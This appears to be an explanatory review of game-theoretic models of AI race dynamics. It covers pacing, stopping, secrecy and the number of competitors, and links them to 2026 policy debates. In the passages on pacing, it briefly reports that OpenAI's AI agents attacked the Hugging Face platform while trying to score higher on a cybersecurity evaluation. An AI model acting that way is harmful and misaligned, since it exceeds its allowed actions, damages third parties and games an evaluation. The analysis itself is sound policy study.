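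If both stop at once, each firm's future is worth 10 years of current profit. If both race until disaster strikes, it is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25), or 1.18 years. When one firm stops before the other, the values depend on the lag. In this table, the first firm stops while its rival races on until the news arrives, and both values count from the moment of the first stop:

| Average detection lag | Value to the firm that stops first | Value to the firm that stops second |
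|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 5 weeks | 8.90 | 9.53 |

If the average lag is longer than 15 years, a firm does worse by stopping alone than by continuing to race, so both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium. Both stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so a long lag makes disaster possible but not inevitable.

Stopping is still worthwhile with a lag of fifteen years, because a successful joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. This holds even though the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing the stop before the disaster happens. If the technology is less dangerous, stopping depends more on the rival noticing quickly. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, the critical lag falls to 7 years.

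With a lag shorter than 15 years, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would rather stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing until it has proof that the first has stopped. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for the other to stop first, which economists call a war of attrition.

How long the firms hold out depends on what they gain by it. With a lag of five weeks, stopping second is worth only 0.63 years of profit more than stopping first, and each firm loses about 7.5 years of profit in value for every year that both keep going. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the average distance the firms go past the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the lag. Their proof is conservative, and in this example it applies only to average lags shorter than about 20 days.

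### When a rival may never stop

The firms have so far been certain that their rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational. With the same numbers and an average lag of two years, there are three zones:

| Trust in the rival | What rational firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They never stop |
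| 9% to 17% | They either stop at once or never stop |
| Above 17% | They may still stop at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

In the top zone, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise keep racing, so it can't be certain that two rational firms will both race forever. At 50 percent trust, the chance that both race forever is at most 4 percent.

These zones depend on two ways of stopping. The firms can agree to stop at the same moment, but each is then tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Fast detection strengthens that temptation, because a firm can get that proof before the extra racing has done much damage. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Fast detection makes this easier, because the first firm spends less time stopped while its rival gets further ahead.

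As detection gets faster, early stopping can therefore disappear before it returns. When trust is about 8 percent, the firms can stop together if the average lag is longer than about 2.3 years. If the lag is between 7 months and 2.3 years, continuing in order to check on the rival is too tempting, but stopping first is still too risky, so the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Below 7 months, a firm does better by stopping first.

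This makes little difference to safety at such low levels of trust. If each firm really has an 8 percent chance of being rational, the chance that both are is below 1 percent, and disaster is certain if even one firm never stops. The same is true to a lesser degree in the top zone. At 50 percent trust, rational firms are very likely to stop, but there is a 75 percent chance that at least one firm isn't rational.

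The effect matters more if the technology is less dangerous, because racing is then less harmful and a firm needs more trust before it will stop. The paper's formulas imply that, with a hazard of 0.6 and trust of 38 percent, the firms can stop together if the average lag is four years but not if it is two and a half. If the lag is one and a half years, a firm does better by stopping first. Both firms are rational in 14 percent of cases, so whether they manage to stop matters more.

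These results bear on proposals for inspecting AI laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, which should shorten the detection lag. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that an agreement between competitors to slow down could break American antitrust law, because a court might treat it as a restriction on output. That objection applies to a joint stop on an agreed date. If one firm stops first and lets its rivals observe that it has stopped, it has not made an agreement, so good monitoring may be useful even where companies can't legally coordinate.

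### Unknown hazards, old technology and stops that don't last

The model's upper limit depends on both firms knowing exactly how the hazard rises, but real developers disagree about this. In the market-share example with *γ* = 1, suppose firm B wrongly believes the technology is half as dangerous as it is. If A stops at 3.47, B goes on to 4.40, and the chance of disaster rises from 78 to 91 percent. Over this range, B's sincere optimism makes it behave much like a crazy type. A can no longer count on B to stop when it does, so A has less reason to stop at 3.47.

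The upper limit also holds with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh explain that each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and the same reasoning then applies to the remaining firms until the last one stops. But this again requires every firm to be rational and to see every stop immediately. If each firm independently has a 90 percent chance of being rational, the chance that all of them are rational is 81 percent with two firms and 59 percent with five.

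More depends on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider the opposite case, in which the hazard stays at the highest level reached even after both firms have stopped. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard, and a firm should stop only if its percentage gain from progress is no more than

*λ*′(*t*)/(*r* + *λ*(*t*)),

where *λ*′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising and *r* is the discount rate.

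In the market-share example, this fraction never exceeds *κ*, which is 0.4, while the gain from progress at *γ* = 1 is 0.8, so the upper limit disappears. A firm that expects its rival to stand still will prefer to go on, however dangerous the technology gets. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level also prolongs the race in this version, because firms that already face a large risk have less future left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this the "nothing left to lose" effect.

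AI probably falls somewhere between the two cases. A firm that stops training new models no longer risks losing control of a more capable one, but people can still misuse the models it has already released. The larger this remaining danger is, the less the firms gain by stopping.

The proof also requires stops to be permanent, but no real stop so far has been. After its AI agents attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training and its work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the delay.

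If a firm can restart, its rival can no longer be sure that the race is over when it stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat of a restart could then keep a race going past the upper limit. The same threat could help the firms stop much earlier. In the market-share example, suppose both have stopped at 1.01, and each will resume the race to 3.47 if it sees the other restart. Resuming would cost each firm about a third of the value of its future profits, so neither would restart if the other could see it immediately. If a company keeps doing research during a pause, outsiders may not be able to tell when the pause has ended, which makes it harder to deter a restart this way.

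## Holding development to the pace of safety research

Companies that can restart after a pause can also slow down instead of stopping. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means that companies take long enough over each model to make it safe, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Later that month, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh asked when two firms that care only about profit would pace development without a government making them.

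In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time, whereas the firms in *Racing to Ruin* could only stop for good. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which stands for both research on controlling AI and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, but only while the leader's capability is above the safety level.

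In the model, research costs nothing, and a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns e^(*αA* − *βB*). The firm's own progress therefore raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain if they advance together.

### Waiting for the follower

A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

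| The firm's position | What it does |
|---|---|
| Behind its rival | Full speed until it catches up |
| Level with its rival, below the safety level | Full speed |
| Level with its rival, at the safety level | Speed *g* |
| Level with its rival, a little above the safety level | Pauses until safety catches up |
| Level with its rival, far above the safety level | Full speed |
| Ahead of its rival | Whatever pays best while the rival is catching up |

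A leader at the safety level often does best to slow to *g* and let the follower catch up. It gives up its lead, but once the follower has caught up, both hold to *g* and the danger never arises. The follower has no reason to slow down before then, because its progress adds no danger while it is behind, and a wider gap would make the leader less willing to wait. A leader already above the safety level may race a little further before pausing, to keep its lead longer.

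### The two cutoffs

Suppose the hazard is a constant *λ* whenever capability is above the safety level, and the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*) without risk. With a discount rate of *r*, each unit of current profit is then worth

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate *α* − *β*, but the hazard adds to the discount rate, so the value is

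1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

Pacing is worth more than racing if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra growth from racing. Below this cutoff the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because either can secure at least the racing payoff by going at full speed, whatever its rival does.

The upper cutoff comes from the choice of a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to *g*, it avoids the danger and its profits grow at rate *gα* − *β*. If it races, they grow at *α* − *β*. The rival's progress reduces this growth by *β* either way, so slowing down lowers it by (1 − *g*)*α*. When the hazard exceeds that amount, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

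If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

In the numerical example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *r* is 3 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, and racing 1/2.9, or about 0.345. The unit of time is arbitrary, but if the discount rate of 3 stands for 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then 3 percent a year, and two firms that race for 30 years have a 59 percent chance of disaster.

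Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Suppose the leader is at the safety level and 0.1 ahead of the follower. If it slows to 0.5, the follower catches up after 0.2 time units. What the leader gets, per unit of its current profit, depends on what the follower does next:

| | Follower paces once level | Follower always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows down** | 0.3699 | 0.3396 |
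| **Leader keeps racing** | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

Against a follower that always races, slowing down buys only a short safe period and costs the leader its lead. But the possible loss is much smaller than the possible gain, so the leader doesn't need much trust. With a constant hazard, it should slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17 percent likely to pace. For a lead of 0.2, at which it earns 1.8 times as much as the follower, the figure is 48 percent. With a lead above about 0.29, the leader races on even if it is certain that the follower would pace. (The trust figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper.)

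In this model, a leader that is far ahead has more to lose by waiting for its rival. A large lead therefore has the opposite effect from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where such a leader can take full precautions and still win.

Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. If two firms are exactly level and one slows alone, it falls behind, and the other firm's progress still exposes both to the danger.

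The lower cutoff implies that if two firms both start at the safety level and can see each other's progress, then pacing is an equilibrium whenever both would earn more from pacing than from racing. They may fail to coordinate on pacing, but they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Faster safety, greater danger and patience

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety research, a more dangerous technology and greater patience all favour pacing. Each can make pacing an equilibrium or stop racing from being one.

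Faster safety research works mainly by reducing what a firm gains from racing. If safety advances at 0.9, a pacing firm makes nine tenths of the progress it could make at full speed. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium if *g* is below 0.1, and pacing is the only equilibrium if *g* is above 0.55.

But faster safety research doesn't always eliminate the racing equilibrium. If the hazard is proportional to the gap between capability and safety, racing builds up danger very slowly when safety research moves fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard is about 6.4 times the gap. If it were less than 4 times the gap, racing would remain an equilibrium no matter how close *g* came to 1.

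A more dangerous technology makes pacing easier to sustain because racing puts more of the firms' own future profits at risk. This is the same risk compensation as in the earlier models. If a constant hazard falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the firms can no longer sustain pacing, which carried no risk, and they race instead, with a 33 percent chance of disaster in the first time unit.

Patience matters only if the hazard grows during the race. The worst danger then comes late, and an impatient firm discounts it heavily. In that case, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12. This is above the upper cutoff, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

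One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down now is that the attack on Hugging Face showed how much damage a more capable group of misaligned agents could do. In the model, a higher estimate of the danger makes voluntary restraint easier.

The other reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could make restraint easier or harder. Suppose the firms' top speed in the numerical example doubles while safety research stays at 0.5. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, the value of racing rises from 0.345 to 0.526. This is more than the 0.4 from pacing, so the firms can no longer sustain pacing. If the hazard is instead proportional to the gap, faster development raises the hazard faster. The value of racing then falls to 0.318, and the firms can still sustain pacing.

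### Promises, threats and taking turns

The racing and pacing strategies depend only on the current state. Fudenberg and Koh also consider all subgame-perfect equilibria, in which firms can respond to anything that has happened. In an obvious candidate, both firms pace under the threat that if either ever deviates, both will race forever.

With a constant hazard below the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing in exactly the same cases as before. In the RAND report's repeated game, by contrast, the threat of retaliation made restraint much easier. The threat makes no difference here because the pacing strategy already responds to a firm that breaks away. That firm gets ahead, and its rival responds to the gap by going to full speed to catch up.

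If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms are impatient enough, they race from the start in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and a hazard of 0.4, the proof requires a discount rate above 4.6.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. It holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount rate is above *α* and *g* is above one half. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so if one firm pauses, whatever its rival does to protect itself also protects the paused firm. Pausing therefore guarantees a firm a minimum payoff, which rules out any equilibrium so dangerous that the firm would get less. The limit can't rule out racing between the cutoffs, because racing is an equilibrium there.

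Cooperation between the firms can be unsafe. If a firm's own progress raises its profits faster than discounting and the hazard together reduce their value, the firms can reach an equilibrium in which they take turns racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would from pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid. In the numerical example, this equilibrium would require much more patient firms, for instance with a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6.

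### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how advanced their latest models are. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed deployment lag *L*. A new model brings in no revenue, poses no risk and stays hidden from the rival until *L* time units after the firm develops it.

A firm that has promised to pace can now race in secret. By the time its first faster model comes out, it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival then races too, but can't close the gap. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

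(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first term is the period before the rival responds, and the second is the race that follows. With no lag, the total is 0.345, the same as racing openly. It rises towards 0.417 as the lag gets longer, and it reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, at a lag of about 0.61. With any longer lag, the firms can't sustain pacing. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

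| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing works | In years, if one unit is 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

Secrecy can therefore create a prisoner's dilemma where there was none before, because both firms still prefer pacing to racing but each would cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies in July, and it fits best if they can hide much of their progress. At a hazard of 1 or more, cheating would not be worthwhile even if the lag never ended, because the cheater's own technology would be too dangerous to it.

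The limit of 18 years is long because growth in this example is slow, with a firm's own progress at full speed raising its profits by less than 7 percent a year. The size of the cheater's lead is a more useful measure. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing fails if a firm can secretly build a lead that lets it earn 2.5 times as much as its rival. At a hazard of 0.6, earning 14 percent more is enough, and a firm in a fast-growing industry might achieve that within months.

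The model can't easily represent an industry where racing makes profits grow very fast, because it requires firms to discount the future at a higher rate than their profits grow when both race. If those profits grew at 50 percent a year, the firms would have to discount the future at more than 50 percent a year.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes. The September essay calls these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to pace development. According to the follow-up published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic has begun working with them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company would adopt the idea too. But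 evaluators shorten the lag only if rivals hear what they find. An evaluator who checks a company's safety practices and reports accidents, but keeps the capability of its unreleased models confidential, does not reduce the temptation to race in secret.

Elon Musk also endorsed pacing, but he did not expect research to slow down and suggested that companies could hold back new capabilities from release (see Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding them back would lengthen the lag between internal and deployed models, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

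It would also prevent disasters only if the danger comes from deployment, as the model assumes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, not while serving customers. If hidden models are dangerous too, secret racing is somewhat less tempting because the risk comes before the profit, but a rival that is keeping its promise faces a danger it can't see.

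### Who slows down first

Two months before Amodei's essay, employees of AI companies described much the same problem in a statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the number later reached 1,386.

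In a comment on the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. This matches the leader, which gets less by slowing down alone (0.3396) than by racing (0.3448). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge matters a great deal between the two cutoffs, where the firms need no new incentive to pace, only enough confidence that their rivals will too.

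Conditional promises don't necessarily provide that confidence. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every company makes this promise, they can all keep racing without breaking it. For a slowdown to begin, one company has to go first or they all have to start together.

Developers may also have a limited time in which to start a pause. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that OpenAI responded to the employees' statement by saying that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. In the numerical example with a constant hazard of 0.9, suppose two equally advanced firms start at the safety level and race ahead of it. After about 0.12 time units, or 3.7 years on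 the 30-year scale, even a joint pause is no longer in their interest. Safety would take just as long again to catch up, the hazard would stay the same during the wait, and the firms would rather keep growing.

The model assumes that safety advances at the same speed, *g*, whatever the firms do. Amodei's case for pacing depends on using the extra time well. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak AI models of the time, and that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If so, *g* depends on how capable the AI models are, and pacing too early would gain little. Firms might also raise *g* by moving staff and computing power into safety research, but each would then have some reason to leave the work to its rival, since both benefit from a higher safety level.

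Writers also disagree somewhat about what pacing means. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it means controlling when companies develop AI above a set level of capability. Such a rule could hold development to the speed of safety research only if the regulator sets the dates based on the progress of that research.

### Rules that might protect incumbents

The case for government rules is clearest below the lower cutoff, where the firms prefer racing to pacing. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 to each firm and pacing only 0.4. The firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. If each firm also had to pay a fine after a disaster equal to a tenth of a time unit's profits (three years' worth on the 30-year scale), racing would be worth no more than pacing. Like the liability that Tan proposes, the fine works only if the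 firms survive to pay it. In the November essay, Amodei asks for regulation in addition to existing liability, and says that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on this point, but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and objects that its attempt to lead by example also draws others into the race.

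Other critics think that rules would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow for this view. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) answers Amodei's essay with an account by Horowitz's business partner, Marc Andreessen. Andreessen said that Biden administration officials had told investors not to fund AI start-ups, because the industry would consist of two or three big companies working closely with the government. The article adds that nineteenth-century American railroads used federal regulation to guarantee their profits.

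A related complaint is that safety rules most burden developers of open models, which anyone can download and change. Members of Andreessen's firm argue in Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI* that a proposed California law, SB 1047, would have made such developers monitor and control what other people did with their models. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, sees the dispute as partly about money, since open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only 4 percent of the revenue. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which, like Andreessen's firm, signed an open letter in support of open models. Both articles appeared before Amodei's essay, so their objections are to earlier proposals.

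The model can't settle this argument, because its main assumptions exclude the situation the critics describe. It assumes that *α* is larger than *β*, so the firms profit from advancing together and would never slow down without some danger. If *β* were larger, each firm would lose more from its rival's progress than it gained from its own. The lower cutoff would then be negative, and both firms would earn more by slowing down even if the technology were perfectly safe.

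Development costs would have a similar effect. Research is free in the model, but PJ Media puts the industry's capital spending at about $450 billion in 2025 and expects $700–870 billion in 2026. Slowing down could save companies money, so an agreement to do so is not, on its own, good evidence that they are worried about safety. The model also leaves out customers and new competitors, whom a cartel would harm.

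In the model, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, so in one respect pacing is the opposite of protecting an incumbent. Amodei's plan does not go that far. He proposes coordinating with China, but also restricting sales of advanced chips to China so that a slowdown does not let Beijing overtake the United States. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", while Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

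Holding a follower back can also weaken the leader's reason to pace. Suppose chip controls limit the follower to a speed of 0.5 in the numerical example, with a constant hazard of 0.9. The follower can then never catch up or speed up in response if the leader starts to race. Racing is worth 0.417 to the leader and pacing is worth 0.4, so the leader races. American companies might still restrain one another, since each could respond if another sped up, but they would no longer face the threat of a response from China.

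## The number of competitors and a calibrated AI race

Most of the race models covered so far have two players, but several companies are developing advanced AI, and governments can change that number through merger rules or public projects. In the riskless patent race, extra rivals made the discovery come sooner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how extra rivals affect the danger when each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety.

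Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

A small example, whose formulas do not come from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose *N* firms share the industry's resources equally. A firm that puts a share *x* of its resources into speed reaches AGI at a hazard rate of *x*/*N* per year. It puts the rest into safety, and if it reaches AGI first, the chance of disaster is *x*. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the other firms 0, while a disaster gives every firm −4. The discount rate is 10 percent.

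A firm's own success is worth 1 − 5*x* to it. As in the patent race with running costs, the firm raises its speed until the marginal gain equals the value of still being in the race, *W*. Here that means 1 − 10*x* = *W*. If all the firms choose the same *x*, the condition becomes

(6*N* − 1)*x*² + *x* − 0.1*N* = 0.

| Firms | Share for speed, and chance of disaster | Average wait | Value to each firm when someone reaches AGI | Chance of disaster if every firm's resources double |
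|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 13.7 years | 0.63 | 6.2% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 10.3 years | 0.06 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 9.4 years | −0.13 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 8.7 years | −0.28 | 12.2% |

A lone firm hurries only to get the prize sooner. A firm with rivals also hurries because doing so raises its chance of winning and lowers theirs, and it ignores the harm a disaster would do to them.

The fourth column changes sign between two firms and three. With three firms, each has only a one-in-three chance of the prize but suffers from any disaster, so it expects a net loss when somebody reaches AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size at which the sign changes, which is 2.25 firms in the example.

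Beyond that size, the firms keep racing towards an event that they expect to make them worse off. In the three-firm race, each firm expects to lose 0.07, but a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.18 because its rivals would carry on, as in the patent race with a shared disaster. Dziuda gives the same reason in UChicago Harris (2026), a summary from the school where two of the authors work. The negative value is an average over which firm succeeds first, and a firm's own success is still worth 0.47 to it.

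The last column shows why extra resources have opposite effects below and above the critical size. With one or two firms, AGI is beneficial on average, and firms move fast partly to get it sooner. Extra resources bring it sooner anyway, so the firms devote a larger share to safety. With three or more, AGI is harmful on average, and firms hold back partly to delay it. When all firms have more resources, one firm's restraint delays AGI by less, so each holds back less.

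UChicago Harris uses this to argue for a policy of limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the example, doubling the resources of two firms lowers the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points, but it halves the wait for AGI from 10.3 to 5.2 years. If governments need that time to prepare, the policy could easily do more harm than good.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can gain by committing to safer development. Suppose one of the three firms commits to a speed share of 8 percent. Its rivals lower theirs from 10.7 to 10.3 percent, because a firm with better prospects has less reason to take risks. The overall chance of disaster falls from 10.7 to 9.7 percent. Even the committed firm expects to lose slightly less than before, although most of the benefit goes to its rivals.

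A cautious public project could also help, and according to UChicago Harris, Switzerland is pursuing something similar. In the example, adding a public laboratory that was as large as each of the three private ones and devoted 5 percent of its resources to speed would lower the chance of disaster to 10.0 percent. The private firms would become very slightly less careful in response, whereas UChicago Harris expects such a project to make them more cautious. The chance of disaster still falls in the example because the public laboratory sometimes wins.

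### When more rivals mean more care

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three authors, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the number of players. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology. A looser version, with a higher *x*, is more powerful. If any version passes an unknown danger threshold, a disaster strikes everyone. If none does, each player's chance of winning is proportional to *x*^*α*, where *α* is decisiveness, as in Vickers's contest. The payoff is −1 for a disaster, 0 for losing and *π* for winning.

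In any equilibrium where the players don't randomize, they all choose the same restrictions. A player whose version is tighter than its loosest rival's can loosen it to match and improve its chances without adding risk, because the rival's version would pass the threshold first.

How loose the restrictions are depends only on the player who most wants to win. Suppose two players race with a decisiveness of 3, and risk rises in proportion to *x*. If both think winning is 1 percent as good as a disaster is bad, the safest equilibrium has a 0.7 percent chance of disaster. If one of them instead thinks winning is 10 percent as good, both loosen their restrictions and the chance rises to 6.7 percent.

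Polborn illustrates *π* with the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton first considered the possibility of igniting the atmosphere or the ocean, he thought Nazi rule would be better than any risk of ending humanity, which corresponds to a *π* of zero. He later reportedly accepted a risk of up to three in a million. In the model, neither limit would have made the world safer if a rival had been willing to accept more risk.

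More players make this race safer. With *π* at 0.1, the lowest equilibrium chances of disaster are as follows:

| Players | Decisiveness 3 | Decisiveness 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34.4% |

(Polborn's formula gives lower figures for large groups, such as 21 percent for ten players at a decisiveness of 30. It checks only that no player gains by loosening its restrictions slightly. At 21 percent, a player would gain by raising *x* by a tenth in one go. The table uses the paper's full condition, which also rules out such jumps.)

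A lone developer would take no risk because it has no rival to beat, and the danger is greatest with two players. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, since a player can't prevent a disaster by being careful alone.

The two papers disagree because they differ on whether a losing player can still cause harm. Among *N* equal players, a small increase in *x* raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. In Polborn's contest everyone deploys, so a careless player adds the same danger however many rivals it has, and more rivals only reduce the gain from carelessness. In the worked race between firms, carelessness does harm only if the careless firm wins, which happens one time in *N*. The expected harm therefore shrinks faster than the gain as *N* grows, and the ratio of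 gain to harm is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*, which rises from 0.5 for two firms to 0.8 for five.

The AI race is closer to Polborn's contest because each company deploys its own systems. But that contest assumes the same threshold for every version, so ten equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one. If each system could fail in its own way, every new company would add another chance of disaster.

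### What a month of delay is worth

These models show whether risk rises or falls, but not by how much. Gan tries to quantify a race between three AI laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

At full speed, each laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on more capable models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, and research speeds up as the models improve. The takeoff period then lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three months.

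A year of safety research at the 5 percent share builds up knowledge that cuts the hazard at each later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Half of the hazard at full speed is transition risk, and the other half is state risk, which grows with time. Slowing down therefore gives safety research more time but also leaves the laboratories exposed for longer at each level.

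The "value of a month" is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. At a research share of 50 percent, an extra month removes about 0.108 of hazard through added safety knowledge and adds 0.026 through longer exposure. Gan puts the net value at 8.3 percent after rounding. If the chance of disaster were 75 percent, a month's delay at that rate would lower it to about 73 percent.

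A laboratory weighs this against what it would lose by delaying. A month's delay loses it 0.25 percent through discounting. The delay also lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize, because each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08. In the calibration, the prize makes up half of what the laboratories stand to gain, and the lower chance of winning it adds a loss of about 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent per month.

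One laboratory's delay reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard, so the laboratory gains a third of the value of a month. It accepts a delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. If a common rule slowed all three laboratories together, none would fall behind the others, and each would benefit from the whole reduction in hazard. They would then gain from further delay until the value of a month fell to 0.25 percent.

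The results are far apart. Racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 5.8 percent. (If the rule also required a quarter of all computing power to go to safety research, the chance would be 4.1 percent.)

Research would continue under the common rule, although its share of computing power would be only 0.06 percent. Computing power would grow almost 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share would exceed all the computing power the laboratories had at the start. The result therefore depends on companies continuing to build data centres at today's pace while hardly using them for research. A rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

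### How much of the haste comes from the prize

A common rule removes two reasons for haste: the contest for the prize and each laboratory's disregard for the harm to the others. Gan calculates what would happen if only one of them disappeared:

| What drives the laboratories | They accept a month's delay if it is worth at least | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and the uncounted harm | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
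| The uncounted harm only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| The prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, or 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories first start counting the harm to others, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

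The order matters because the effects of the two reasons multiply. A laboratory that counts only a third of the harm needs three times as much benefit before it accepts a delay, which triples the weight of both the prize and discounting. Neither reason alone would make the laboratories race nearly this fast.

The 75 percent figure, the 18 months and the number of laboratories are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest for the prize then explains 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, for an average of 44 percent. The uncounted harm explains slightly more of the gap than the contest does.

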